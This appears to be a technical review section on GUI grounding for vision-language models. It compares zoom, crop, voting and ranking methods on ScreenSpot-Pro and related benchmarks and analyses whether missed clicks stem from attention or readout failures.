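*ScaleDiag* (2026) tests the closer look more directly. It centres each crop on the correct target, so the target is always included, and asks for a single click, leaving repeated sampling to a separate experiment. It describes the effect of closer crops as "difficulty-gated" and groups cases by the share of the screenshot the target fills, which suggests that the benefit depends on how small the target was in the full screenshot.

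### Clicks that move when the icon hasn't changed

An empty border seems to help because it changes where the model clicks. When Zhang and colleagues added one to the screenshots in ScreenSpot-Pro and ran GTA1 again, its click moved by 193 pixels on average, about two and a half times the width of the benchmark's average target on a 4K screen.

This average could come from a few clicks that moved a long way. If one click in ten moved 1,900 pixels and the others didn't move, the average would be 190. The effect on accuracy is consistent with this pattern, because most outcomes stayed the same.

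According to the caption for these results, the border made 7.3% of the originally correct clicks wrong and 7.8% of the originally wrong clicks correct. But the paper's other figures fit only if both percentages are shares of all cases. At least one of the two clicks was correct in 57.5% of cases, 7.7 points more than the 49.8% for the original click alone. That matches 7.8% of all cases, allowing for rounding. If the 7.8% referred only to the originally wrong clicks, which were about half of the total, the difference would be 3.9 points.

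The border made about 15% of the correct clicks wrong (7.3 out of 49.8) and corrected about 15% of the wrong ones (7.8 out of 50.2). Overall accuracy hardly moved, from 49.8% to about 50.3%. The border changed the outcome in roughly 239 of the 1,581 cases, but comparing only the two scores would hide this.

This is more telling because the border is 28 pixels wide. GTA1 belongs to a family of models that divide images into squares of 28×28 pixels, so the border shifts the screenshot by a whole number of squares. Apart from slight rescaling, each square contains the same part of the screen as before. The encoder mixes neighbouring squares, so the visual tokens may still change a little, but the icon is no easier to see. Its position in the image does change, and so do the coordinates that the model has to write.

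Zhang and colleagues trace the problem partly to those numbers, because a small shift on the screen can require a completely different sequence of digits. They also suspect that training sets contain too few large screenshots with small targets. In their test, clicks moved further on high-resolution screens and with small targets.

Instability also occurs outside professional software. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested GTA1-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on archived web pages that they could redraw in different ways. For each of 390 steps, they compared results on the original page and a changed version. With three models, two kinds of instruction, and runs with and without written reasoning, this gave 4,680 comparisons for each change.

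A new visual style with a new order of buttons changed the outcome in 14.9% of comparisons. It turned 378 correct clicks wrong and 320 wrong clicks correct, a net loss of about one percentage point, which the team couldn't distinguish from zero. Displaying the page at 70% of its normal size changed almost the same share of outcomes, 15.5%, but it turned 485 correct clicks wrong and only 241 wrong clicks correct, a net loss of about five points.

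The comparison with 70% zoom is evidence that size matters beyond general instability. But the models may still have been able to see the smaller elements. Wang and colleagues found that some clicks landed where the target had been before the page shrank, which they attribute to memorised positions. When they shrank only the text, they found no significant net loss in any of the twelve configurations they tested.

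The kind of instruction also mattered. Under the new style, GTA1's outcomes changed in 9.7% of cases when the instruction named the target, but in 21.5% when it described the target by its position relative to another element. The pages and targets were the same in both cases, so unstable clicks can come from uncertainty about which element is meant, not just from small targets on large screens.

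### How a vote turns instability into accuracy

If a border spoils about as many clicks as it repairs, running the model on more bordered copies doesn't make any single click more accurate. The gain comes from combining them. Suppose that each click has a 40% chance of hitting the export icon, that wrong clicks scatter over the screen, and that all clicks are independent. Two hits out of five are then enough to form the largest group, and the chance of getting at least two is

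$$1 - 0.6^5 - 5 \cdot 0.4 \cdot 0.6^4 \approx 0.66.$$

The vote raises accuracy on this icon from 40% to 66%, although the model sees it no better than before.

The result reverses if the wrong clicks agree. Suppose every miss lands on the "duplicate layer" icon next to the export icon. The export icon now needs three of the five clicks to win, which happens only 32% of the time, so the vote does worse than a single click. Voting therefore corrects errors better when they are scattered than when they land in the same place. A real gain from voting isn't just luck from trying more often, because the correct place has to get more clicks than any other.

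MVP relies on wrong clicks scattering, but they don't always do so, and adding crops soon stops helping. GTA1 scores 61.0% with two crops, 61.7% with four and 60.6% with ten. Zhang and colleagues explain that clicks from additional views tend to gather around a few fixed positions, so further votes rarely change the winner. They also tried replacing the vote with a second model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which they trained to choose among candidate clicks marked as numbered red dots on the screenshot. This scored 62.8% with GTA1's clicks, about one point better than the vote, but was no better than the vote with Qwen3-VL-8B's clicks.

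Voting doesn't require changing the image. GUI-RC, the method in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025), runs a model repeatedly on the same screenshot, with random sampling so that its predictions vary. It draws a small square around each predicted point and selects the area where the most squares overlap. Every attempt uses identical pixels, so any improvement must come from combining the attempts.

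Instability also makes the smaller gains in GTA1's results less certain. If two equally good methods disagreed on 239 cases, as the runs with and without a border did, and each disagreement was equally likely to favor either one, the net difference would typically be about 15 cases ($\sqrt{239}$), or one percentage point. By this rough standard, the 1.8 points between bordered copies and crops at original size are weak evidence that cropping helped. The 2.6 points from enlargement are more convincing, and the 7.5 points from the bordered copies are far too many to be chance. Voting probably makes results steadier, which would make the margin of error smaller.

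A gain from voting over several views therefore does not show that small detail was unreadable. If GTA1 misses an icon on the plain screenshot but hits it on most of the bordered copies, the original image contained enough detail for a correct click. The detail may still have been poor, since a barely legible icon could make the model's clicks vary between two places, and clicks did become less stable as targets shrank. But the model can still detect the target in that case, and it needs a closer look only when it cannot detect the target at all.

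### Corrected and lost clicks

*GUI-AIMA* tests zooming without a vote. Its 3-billion-parameter model uses its attention to choose visual tokens instead of writing coordinates. The software then crops an area around the first prediction, 448 pixels in size by default, and the model's second answer replaces its first. The table shows the results on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Second pass | Wrong clicks corrected | Correct clicks lost | Net change | Accuracy |
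|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 47.1% |
| Crop only | 156 | 107 | +49 | 50.2% |
| Crop, enlarged 1.5 times | 208 | 48 | +160 | 57.2% |
| Crop, enlarged 2 times | 215 | 33 | +182 | 58.6% |
| Crop, enlarged 3 times | 219 | 42 | +177 | 58.3% |
| Crop, enlarged 4 times | 224 | 48 | +176 | 58.2% |

The paper defines the corrected cases as "offset predictions", meaning clicks that missed the target by a small distance, but the corrected and lost columns together account for every outcome that changed. In every row, adding the corrected cases and subtracting the lost ones gives the reported accuracy. For example, an accuracy of 47.06% is 744 correct clicks out of 1,581, and 744 + 215 − 33 = 926, or 58.57%.

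Cropping alone changed 263 outcomes and cropping with twofold enlargement changed 248, but the net gain was almost four times as large with enlargement. Without it, many of the second pass's corrections are offset by new errors, as happened when the empty border was added for GTA1. Cropping alone lost 107 clicks, or 14% of those that were originally correct, which is almost the same proportion as GTA1 lost to the border. The net gain of 49 is still more than chance would usually produce, and the paper attributes it to the removal of irrelevant parts of the screen that had distracted the model.

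In all 107 of these losses, the first click was correct and the crop was centred on it, so the crop included at least part of the target. A narrow crop may have removed a label or panel that helped to identify the icon, but enlarging the same crop cut the losses to 33 without restoring any of the surroundings. Missing context can therefore explain at most a minority of the losses.

The distances of the misses also suggest that enlargement contributes to the gain. Of the 837 clicks that missed in the first pass, 306 were within five visual tokens of the target's box, and 158 of those were within one. After cropping alone, 123 misses were within one token, compared with 39 after twofold enlargement. Part of the drop from 123 to 39 may come from the measure, because a token in an enlarged crop covers less of the screen, so the same error spans more tokens. This doesn't affect the counts of corrected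 and lost clicks.

Enlargement adds 8.4 points here beyond cropping alone, compared with 2.6 for GTA1. One likely reason is that this model clicks the centre of a chosen visual token, so its possible clicks lie on a grid and some small targets may fall between the grid points. A model that writes coordinates can in principle give the coordinates of any pixel, however coarse its visual tokens are.

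With tokens of 28×28 pixels, the chance that a token's centre falls inside the 24-pixel icon is $(24/28)^2$, or 73%. In the other 27% of cases, the model can't hit the icon by choosing a single token, even if it recognises the icon perfectly. Cropping at original size places a new grid over the same pixels, so an icon that contained a centre before may no longer contain one. This could account for some of the 107 lost clicks. Enlarging the crop by a factor of 1.5 puts neighbouring centres less than 19 pixels apart on the original screen, so every 24-pixel icon contains at least one. More enlargement can't improve on that, which fits the small differences between the last four rows of the table.

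The grid is probably less strict than this in practice, since a model that selects several neighbouring tokens can click between their centres. The comparison with GTA1 is also imperfect, because GTA1 is a larger model, its crops were wider, and MVP's voting had already corrected many of its unstable clicks before enlargement could help. Isolating the effect of the answer format would require testing two versions of one model on the same enlarged crops, one that writes coordinates and one that chooses tokens.

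## Is attention a better guide than the model's first guess?

Using attention to choose a crop requires access to the model's internals, and someone has to pick a layer, a query token and a way of combining the heads. The model's first click needs none of this, and the model can be run again on an enlarged crop around that click. If this works equally well, there is little benefit in using attention to choose the crop.

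Attention and the model's first guess should often agree. MVP measures attention after the model has written half of the click's coordinates, so its crops will tend to lie near that click. Attention can do better only when the click lands far from the target and the highest attention stays close to the target.

### Cropping around the first click

Li and colleagues tested three simple ways to zoom in around a click when they introduced ScreenSpot-Pro. All three used OS-Atlas-7B, which scored 18.9% when given the full screenshot.

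- Iterative zooming cuts the image into four quarters, keeps the quarter that contains the click, and repeats this for three rounds. It scored 31.0%.
- Iterative narrowing also halves the width and height each time, but centres each new crop on the latest click. It scored 31.9%.
- ReGround makes a single crop of a fixed size around the first click and takes the second click as final. With crops of 1024×1024 pixels, it scored 40.2%.

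Iterative zooming with fixed quarters can discard the target even when the click misses by only a few pixels, for example when the target is just right of the middle of the screen and the click lands just left of it. Centring the crop on the click avoids this, but it added less than a point.

The size of the crop seems to matter more. On a 4K screen, halving the width and height twice leaves 960×540 pixels, and halving them again leaves 480×270. ReGround's score fell from 40.2% to 25.1% when the team cut its crop to 512×512 pixels. They attribute the drop to lost context, but a small crop around a wrong click is also more likely to leave out the target. The best size also depends on the model, since UGround did best with 768×768 pixels.

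ReGround's score also puts a lower limit on how often the first guess was close. The second click can only be correct if the crop around the first click contains some of the target, so the crop must have contained some of it in at least 40.2% of cases. In at least 21.3% of cases, the first click was wrong but the crop still contained some of the target.

Zooming in around the first click can miss the target when that click is far away. For the instruction "delete file or folder", OS-Atlas clicked near a file tab in a background window, and ReGround zoomed in there instead of on the open file manager. Li and colleagues designed another method, ScreenSeekeR, to avoid this. GPT-4o names the areas likely to contain the target and the elements likely to be next to it, and OS-Atlas then locates and searches those areas. This scored 48.1%, although GPT-4o scored only 0.8% when it had to click by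 itself, so a model that can't click accurately can evidently still be useful for choosing a region.

*UI-Zoomer* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RegionFocus, an earlier method for agents, as zooming in after an action fails, with a crop that is always the same share of the screenshot. On ScreenSpot-Pro, where no action follows the click, RegionFocus crops every case. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it scores 32.1%, about five points more than the model scores in a single pass.

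### Making the first guess more reliable

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zoom in, Click out*, kept the idea of cropping around a click and looked for the settings that make it work. Their method, ZoomClick, has four:

1. **Pre-zoom** chooses the starting point. The model clicks once on the full screenshot and once on each of its four quarters. If the nearest of the four clicks lies within a set distance of the full-screen click, ZoomClick starts from the quarter's click. Otherwise it keeps the full-screen one.
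2. **Depth** is the number of clicks in the sequence. The default of three means two crops after the starting point.
3. **Shrink size** is the factor by which each crop is smaller than the last, normally one half.
4. **Minimal crop size** stops the crop from becoming too small, with a default of 768 pixels.

The width and height of each new crop follow the same rule:

$$\text{new side} = \max(0.5 \times \text{old side},\; 768)$$

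A 4K screenshot therefore gives a first crop of 1920×1080 pixels and a second of 960×768. With pre-zoom, the model runs seven times.

Qwen3-VL-32B rises from 54.0% to 72.1% with these settings. Most of the gain comes from the first crop. Without pre-zoom, one crop around the first click raises the score to 67.2%, and a second raises it to 68.9%. Pre-zoom adds the remaining 3.2 points, but it adds only one point for UI-Venus-72B, a model trained on interfaces. Pre-zoom can move the starting point only up to the set distance, so at the team's recommended 50 pixels it can't correct a first click in the wrong part of the screen.

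Qwen3-VL-32B does much worse without a minimum crop size, dropping to 65.2%. UI-Venus-7B scores about the same with a small minimum or none, and gets worse when the minimum exceeds 640 pixels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that general models depend more on the surroundings, while models trained on interfaces are better at recognising icons in close-ups.

Telling the model about its earlier guess lowered its accuracy. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 54.1% when it saw each crop with no information about that guess, 49.8% when the prompt gave the position of its previous click, and 19.0% when it also received the previous image. The first guess is useful for placing the crop, but giving it to the model as a hint tends to make the model repeat its mistake.

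Tang and colleagues get more information from the first pass by sampling eight answers instead of one. Their method, UI-Zoomer, skips the zoom if the answers agree and the model is confident. Otherwise it discards the quarter of the boxes farthest from the median position and uses the remaining $K$ boxes to set the crop. The centre of the crop is their average centre $\mu$. Its size depends on how much the centres $z_i$ disagree and how large the boxes are, with $s_i$ as the width of box $i$:

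$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i (z_i-\mu)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \left(\frac{s_i}{4}\right)^2$$

The same formula applies to the heights. The crop extends $\gamma\sigma$ from its centre in each direction, with $\gamma = 2.5$ for UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. UI-Zoomer then makes the crop a square with sides of at least 512 pixels.

Suppose the boxes are 80 pixels wide and their centres have a standard deviation of 200 pixels. Then $\sigma = \sqrt{200^2 + 20^2} \approx 201$, and the crop is about 1,005 pixels wide. If the standard deviation is only 20 pixels, the formula gives 141 pixels, so the minimum of 512 pixels applies.

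UI-Venus-7B rises from 50.0% to 61.8% with this method. Measuring the spread to set the crop size adds little over a well-chosen constant, because a crop that always covers 30% of the screenshot's width and height scores 61.35%, about seven fewer correct cases out of 1,581. The size does matter, since a fixed crop of 80% scores only 55.2%.

Zooming in does more here than pick the best of the eight sampled clicks. At least one of UI-Venus-7B's eight clicks is correct in 58.2% of cases (its pass@8). UI-Zoomer is correct in 61.8%, so it must hit some targets that all eight sampled clicks miss.

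Training can also improve the first guess. GUI-Cursor is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to move a cursor towards the target. Its crop around a coarse guess includes the target about 89.7% of the time, so it misses roughly one target in ten before the closer look begins. Jiang and colleagues list its accuracy as 56.5%.

### Choosing a region without clicking first

*RankGround* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to choose the region. It covers the screenshot with a three-by-three grid of overlapping tiles, each half as wide and half as high as the screen. A ranker with two billion parameters takes each tile with the instruction and scores it by the raw value it assigns to "yes" as the answer to whether the tile contains the target. The grounding model then clicks once, on an enlarged copy of the highest-scoring tile.

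The tiles overlap so that targets on a boundary still fit inside one of them. Neighbouring tiles start half a tile apart, so this is guaranteed only for targets up to half as wide and half as high as a tile. The paper overstates the guarantee by extending it to any target smaller than a tile. Few targets in ScreenSpot-Pro exceed the half-tile limit, and 99.75% of all its targets fit completely inside at least one of the nine tiles.

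The top-ranked tile contains the target 88.2% of the time, compared with 23.8% for a tile picked at random. Before Fan and colleagues trained the ranker on screenshots, it already found the right tile 67.1% of the time with its standard prompt and 72.5% with one that mentioned the interface element.

Passing more tiles to the grounding model doesn't help. The top three tiles include the target in 94.8% of cases, but UI-Venus-1.5-8B's accuracy falls from 71.0% with one tile to 56.9% with three. With three tiles, the model produces three clicks, and RankGround chooses between them by the model's confidence in its coordinates, which is a poor guide. Extra tiles are useful only with a good way of combining the clicks.

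In GUI-Lens, the model chooses each crop by writing the corners of a box. The box can be any size and anywhere in the current view, so it doesn't have to be centred on a click. Before the model is first prompted, two other programs read the text on the screen and detect its components, and GUI-Lens lists the positions of both in the prompt. The same model then sees the proposed box drawn on the image and accepts or rejects it. If it rejects the box, the search returns to the full screenshot, so the model can recover from an early mistake, which it can't do in ZoomUI or iterative narrowing. The search ends when the model proposes a click and accepts it.

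### The selectors side by side

The table puts these methods next to MVP. The last column gives accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro without and with the method, in percent.

| Selector | Signal | Crops | Containment rate | Extra model calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative zooming | Quarter containing the click | Up to 3, halving each side | – | Up to 3 | 18.9 → 31.0 (OS-Atlas-7B) |
| Iterative narrowing | Latest click | Up to 3, halving each side | – | Up to 3 | 18.9 → 31.9 (OS-Atlas-7B) |
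| ReGround | First click | 1 of 1024×1024 | At least 40.2% | 1 | 18.9 → 40.2 (OS-Atlas-7B) |
| RegionFocus | Model's own prediction | Fixed share of the screen | – | – | 27.6 → 32.1 (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |
| GUI-Cursor | Coarse guess after training | 1 | 89.7% | – | 56.5 (trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |
| ZoomClick | Clicks on the screen and its quarters | 2, sides of at least 768 | – | 6 | 54.0 → 72.1 (Qwen3-VL-32B) |
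| UI-Zoomer | Spread of 8 sampled boxes | 1, sides of at least 512 | – | Up to 8 | 50.0 → 61.8 (UI-Venus-7B) |
| MVP | Attention at the comma | 4 of 1280×720 | 83.4% | 4 | 49.8 → 61.7 (GTA1-7B) |
| RankGround | Separate ranker | 1 of 9 tiles, each a quarter of the screen | 88.2% (all nine: 99.75%) | None, but one ranker pass | 58.9 → 71.0 (UI-Venus-1.5-8B) |
| GUI-Lens | Box written by the model | Up to 8 in succession | – | 2 or more per crop | 74.8 → 87.9 (GPT-5.5) |

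The ranker and the coarse guess have higher containment rates than attention, but the rates don't measure the same thing. On a 4K screen, a RankGround tile has 2.25 times the area of an MVP crop, so it can more easily include the target. But MVP has four crops, and its 83.4% containment rate may be for single crops or for all four together.

In Fan and colleagues' own tests, replacing the nine tiles with fewer, larger windows raised the untrained ranker's containment rate from 67.1% to 77.3%. But it also raised the rate for a randomly chosen window from 23.8% to 42.4%, so the ranker's advantage over chance fell from 43 points to 35.

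Accuracy also depends heavily on the backbone. RankGround's ranker picks the same tile whichever model does the clicking, so its containment rate is 88.2% with every backbone, but its accuracy ranges from 52.8% with Qwen3-VL-2B to 71.0% with UI-Venus-1.5-8B. A high score in the last column is therefore weak evidence of a good selector.

### Comparisons on the same backbone

MVP and ZoomClick both use Qwen3-VL-32B as their backbone. Their gains on ScreenSpot-Pro are almost equal: MVP raises the model's score from 55.3% to 74.0%, and ZoomClick raises it from 54.0% to 72.1%. MVP needs only three runs for this model, compared with ZoomClick's seven. On UI-Vision, where both start at about 36.5%, MVP gains 7.7 points and ZoomClick 2.6. These results favor MVP, but different teams ran the two methods, and MVP also uses voting.

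Fan and colleagues compared MVP, which is guided by attention, with ZoomIn, which makes a coarse first guess on the full screenshot and refines it in a second call. The table shows accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Backbone | One pass | ZoomIn | MVP | RankGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.7% | 62.0% | 60.2% | 64.3% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 54.6% | 66.7% | 65.9% | 69.3% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 58.9% | 69.0% | 70.9% | 71.0% |
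| Qwen3-VL-2B | 35.4% | 47.8% | 38.5% | 52.8% |
| MAI-UI-2B | 43.6% | 57.4% | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-2B | 48.1% | 59.2% | 56.7% | 64.7% |

ZoomIn does better than MVP with four backbones, equally well with one and worse with one. Most of the differences are under three points, and the smallest could easily be chance. The exception is Qwen3-VL-2B, where MVP gains only 3.1 points. MVP's settings may not suit that model, since the best layer and token for reading attention can vary.

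The vote should have given MVP an advantage, since voting alone produced nearly two thirds of its gain on GTA1. If MVP only matches a single crop around the first guess, its attention crops are probably no better than ZoomIn's, and perhaps worse. MVP is also slower. With Qwen3-VL-8B, one pass takes 0.8 seconds, ZoomIn takes 1.5 and MVP takes 4.6, although MVP makes only one more call than ZoomIn. Fast implementations of attention don't normally store the attention weights, so having to read them may account for some of the extra time.

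RankGround beats ZoomIn with every backbone, by 2.0 to 2.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter models and by about five points for the smaller ones, so a better selector is possible. But the ranker is a vision-language model trained on interfaces, and adding it to a two-billion-parameter backbone roughly doubles the size of the system. Some of the larger gain may come from the ranker supplying information about interfaces that the smaller backbones lack.

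The click-based methods don't rank consistently either. ZoomClick scores higher than UI-Zoomer on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (44.0% against 41.0%) and on UI-Venus-7B (65.7% against 61.8%), again in tests by different teams. *GUI-Lens* tests both with the same setup. ZoomClick leads with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (58.6% against 55.6%) but falls far behind with GLM-5.3-Flash (38.0% against 54.0%). ZoomUI, the other attention-based method, also runs on Qwen2.5-VL, but it rewrites the instruction before it zooms, so comparing its score with UI-Zoomer's would not isolate the effect of attention.

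None of these papers reports a controlled test of attention against the first click. Such a test would use the same backbone and crop size throughout, place one crop by attention and another around the click, and count how often each contains the target. The informative cases would be those where the two crops are in different parts of the screen. Without this test, the evidence supports saying that attention is a workable guide, but not that it is better than the guess the model makes anyway.

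### Closed models and strong models

Attention can't guide zooming for users of many of the most capable models. The companies behind GPT-5.5 and Claude don't give users access to attention weights, so the crop has to be based on the model's written output or come from a separate program. UI-Zoomer's confidence score may also be unavailable, because it needs the probabilities of the model's output tokens.

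GUI-Lens needs only text and images, and it improved all six models tested on the full benchmark. GPT-5.5 rises from 74.8% with a single pass over the whole screenshot to 87.9% with GUI-Lens. Its single-pass score is slightly higher than that of the specialised Indeed-UI-32B. Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 57.4% to 82.3%, and Gemma-4-31B from 7.5% to 69.5%.

Shrinking the screenshots explains part of this pattern. Gemma received each screenshot at about 0.65 megapixels, less than a tenth of a 4K screen, and Claude received it at no more than 2,000 pixels along the longer side. GPT-5.5 accepted images of up to 10.24 megapixels, enough for a full 4K screenshot, and still gained 13.1 points.

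Cropping accounts for most of GPT-5.5's gain. On a sample of 300 cases, it scored 88.7% with the full method and 78.3% without cropping. Removing the list of text and components lowered the score by 1 point, and removing the verification lowered it by 1.7 points. Neither drop is statistically significant. At the same number of zooming steps, GPT-5.5 also did better with crops it chose itself than with crops centred on its clicks.

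For weaker models, the list of positions matters much more. Without it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash drops from 71.7% to 57.7% on the same sample, close to the 58.6% that ZoomClick reaches on the full benchmark. So most of GUI-Lens's lead over click-centred zooming with this model may come from the text reader and the component detector rather than from a better way of choosing crops.

To find out which models benefit, the team studied eight of them on 100 cases and fitted a formula for the expected gain:

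$$\hat\Delta = 0.31\,(C-D)\,K + (1-D)\,\big(0.16\,R + 0.17\,(1-b)\big)$$

$D$ is 1 if the direct click is correct and 0 if not. $C$ is 1 if a window around that click, covering a quarter of the screen, includes the target. $K$ is 1 if the model can pick the target from eight enlarged candidates. $R$ grows with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens the model writes, and $b$ increases from 0 to 1 with the image size the service accepts. The prediction for a model is the average over all cases.

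The first term covers near misses, where a crop around the wrong click would include the target. The second allows for recovery from any wrong click, and is larger for models that reason at length or receive shrunken screenshots. When the team predicted each model's result from a formula fitted to the other seven, the error averaged 3.3 points, compared with 12.5 without the reasoning term. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V4.1 land near the target equally often, but DeepSeek-V4.1, which reasons at length, gains twice as much. Eight models are few for a formula with three fitted numbers, but the result suggests that a model's judgement of each crop matters as well as the crop's location.

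Both terms are zero when the direct click is correct, so a model that rarely misses has little to gain. Among the eight models, the gain shrank as direct accuracy approached 80%. Zooming can still correct individual misses. GPT-6.1-Sol, one of the strongest of the eight, missed a 23-pixel icon labelled "Chip planner" in all three attempts on the original screenshot, but hit it in all three when the screenshot was enlarged by half.

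## When a click misses, had the model already found the right region?

Choosing a good crop and explaining a miss are different problems. A selector can raise accuracy if its crops usually include the target. To explain a particular miss, we need to know whether the region the model attended to on that screenshot included the target. Each case then falls into one of four groups.

| | Click correct | Click wrong |
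|---|---|---|
| Attended region includes the target | Success | Readout failure |
| Attended region leaves the target out | Correct click despite the attention | Attention failure |

Zhang, Pan and colleagues, who designed MVP, report both accuracy and containment rates for GTA1-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. Accuracy gives the column totals and containment gives the row totals, which together narrow down the size of each group.

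### What the totals allow

GTA1 clicks the wrong place in 50.2% of cases when it sees the full screenshot once. If the instruction tokens serve as query tokens, 79.5% of the selected crops include the target and 20.5% leave it out. Even if every case without the target in view were a miss, that would account for only 20.5 of the 50.2 points. In the remaining cases the crops included the target and the click was still wrong:

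$$\text{readout failures} \;\ge\; \text{misses} - (100\% - \text{containment rate}) = 50.2 - 20.5 = 29.7$$

At least 59% of GTA1's misses (29.7 out of 50.2) are therefore readout failures. The paper doesn't calculate this, but its totals limit the possible values to the following ranges, given as shares of all cases.

| | Click correct | Click wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops include the target | 29.3–49.8% | 29.7–50.2% | 79.5% |
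| Crops leave the target out | 0–20.5% | 0–20.5% | 20.5% |
| Total | 49.8% | 50.2% | 100% |

Readout failures likely make up between 59% and 79.5% of the misses. The share would be 79.5%, the same as among all cases, if attention and clicks were unrelated, but a model that attends to the wrong panel will probably click there more often than not.

The minimum holds even if the paper's 79.5% counts individual crops instead of cases, because the containment rate would then be at least as high.

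With the comma between x and y as the query token, the minimum is 67%. But the comma's attention can draw on the x that the model has already written, so the 59% is better evidence of what the model had found before it began to answer. In the same experiment, the minimum is 46% with the first generated token and 2% with the final one. All four calculations use the same GTA1 clicks on the full screenshot and differ only in the token used to read the model's attention.

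The totals aren't enough to fill in the table, because some clicks may be correct even when the crop leaves out the target. RankGround, Fan and colleagues' method, nearly removes this uncertainty. Its clicking model sees only the tile that a separate ranker selects, so it can't hit a target outside that tile. The tile includes the target in 88.2% of cases, and UI-Venus-1.5-8B clicks correctly in 71.0%. So in about 17.2% of all cases, or 59% of the misses, the model missed a target that was in the tile. Targets cut off by the edge of a tile could change these figures slightly. Given the same tiles, the weaker Qwen3-VL-2B clicks correctly in 52.8% of cases, and 75% of its misses occur with the target in the tile. The proportion of readout failures therefore depends on how well the model clicks as well as on how well the region was chosen, though the ranker's tiles don't show what the clicking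 model attended to.

### Misses that survive the crop

An enlarged crop fixes some readout failures but not others. Pass@N, the share of cases in which at least one of N predictions is correct, helps separate the two kinds. For GTA1 with attention-guided crops, Zhang, Pan and colleagues report a Pass@N of 69.0% with two crops, 70.2% with four and 73.0% with ten.

Pass@4 is 20.4 points higher than the accuracy of a single click on the full screenshot. So the model missed on the full screenshot but hit the target on a crop in at least 20.4% of all cases, or 41% of the original misses.

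Another attempt on the full screenshot might also have corrected some of these misses. GTA1 clicked correctly at least once in 57.5% of cases when run with and without the empty border. With two crops the figure is 69.0%, although this may include a third click, made on the full screenshot. With the crops, the model evidently hits many targets that it would miss on a simple repeat.

In other cases, the model misses even when a crop includes the target. With the comma as query token, at least one of the four crops includes the target in at least 83.4% of cases, but at least one click is correct in only 70.2%. So in at least 13.2% of all cases, or about 209 screenshots, the model had an enlarged view of the target and still missed on every crop. With ten crops, this happens in at least 10.4% of cases, or about 164 screenshots.

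These cases could be recognition failures, but we can't be sure that all of them are, because pass@N doesn't record where the wrong clicks landed. Some may have landed just outside the correct icon.

Pass@N can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose GTA1 has narrowed the choice to five similar icons and picks one independently at random on each attempt. It will hit the correct icon at least once in four attempts 59% of the time ($1 - 0.8^4$), even though it can't tell the icons apart. A high pass@N therefore shows that the model can produce a correct click, but not that it had identified the target.

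The team also tested GTA1 on random 1280×720-pixel crops that all contained the target. Pass@N kept rising as they added crops, so GTA1 misses some targets even in crops that contain them.

### Regions in the intermediate layers

*One Forward Beats Two* claims a much larger gap between finding the region and hitting the target. The paper introduces InnerZoom, which replaces the second pass with extra processing of the attended region during the first. To motivate the method, the team measured how often each layer of Qwen3-VL-4B attends to the target.

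They average the queries of all the instruction tokens in a layer, compute how strongly this average attends to each visual token, and average the result over the heads. They keep the 10% of visual tokens with the highest values and join those that touch, including diagonally, into regions. A region $c$ containing $|c|$ tokens gets the score

$$s_c = |c|^{0.7} \sum_{p \in c} h_p$$

where $h_p$ is the value at token $p$. Finally, they draw a box around each region and extend it on every side by 30% of the box's longer side. What the paper calls ROI recall is the share of cases in which the highest-scoring regions cover the target, which makes it a containment rate.

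*One Forward Beats Two* reports how often the model's top-ranked regions include the right one. With only the top region, the average rate over four benchmarks peaks at 69.0% between layers 19 and 23 and falls to 14.0% in the last layer. With the top five regions, the rate reaches 93.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the model's accuracy is 53.1%, and 85.1% on UI-Vision, where its accuracy is 24.9%. The paper concludes that the model often finds the right region but then fails to click accurately.

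By the same subtraction as for GTA1, at least 86% of the misses on ScreenSpot-Pro and 80% on UI-Vision would be readout failures. But these figures count the target as found if it is in any of five regions. For "export the layer", the five might cover the export command in the File menu, the correct icon, the "duplicate layer" icon, a save button and a print button. Choosing among such candidates is a large part of the task, so a model that has only narrowed the search to them hasn't found the target.

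Counting only the top region gives a much weaker result. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy averages 50.3% over the four benchmarks in the paper's main comparison. If the 69.0% comes from the same four, the top region leaves out the target in 31.0% of cases, while the model misses in 49.7%. At least 18.7 of those 49.7 points, or 38% of the misses, are then readout failures, and up to 62% could be attention failures.

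### How often would a random region include the target?

Large or numerous regions often include the target by chance. MVP's four crops can cover four ninths of a 4K screen and all of a 2560×1440 screen. The crops often overlap and so cover less, but the paper doesn't report how often randomly placed crops would include the target.

We can estimate how much this matters in the way that examiners correct multiple-choice tests for guessing. Suppose the model locates the target in a share $p$ of cases, and that in the rest the crops include it with chance $c$. Then

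$$\text{containment rate} = p + (1-p)\,c$$

With a containment rate of 79.5%, $p$ is 77% if the four crops overlap so much that they act as one ($c = 1/9$), and 63% if they don't overlap ($c = 4/9$). The minimum share of misses in which GTA1 had located the target falls from 59% to 54% in the first case and to 26% in the second. Because the crops often overlap, the first case is probably more accurate for 4K screens. The correction would be larger for smaller screens.

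*One Forward Beats Two* doesn't report the size of its boxes either, but its procedure can produce large ones. Extending a square box by 30% on every side multiplies its area by 2.56. If the top 10% of tokens formed a few solid squares, their extended boxes would cover about a quarter of the screen. Long regions grow even more. A toolbar strip 20 tokens wide and 2 high gains 6 tokens on every side, which makes it a 32×14 box with eleven times the area. The score also favours large regions. A region with twice as many tokens and the same average value scores 3.2 times as high.

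A comparison with other boxes of the same size, like the one Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues made for photographs, would show how far the 93.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro exceeds chance.

The 69.0% comes from the best layer, which can only be identified by knowing the correct answers. Each benchmark has hundreds of cases or more, so luck in picking the layer can't have added more than a few points. But a method has to fix its layer in advance. InnerZoom always reads layer 19 and keeps three regions, which cover the target in about 55% to 90% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

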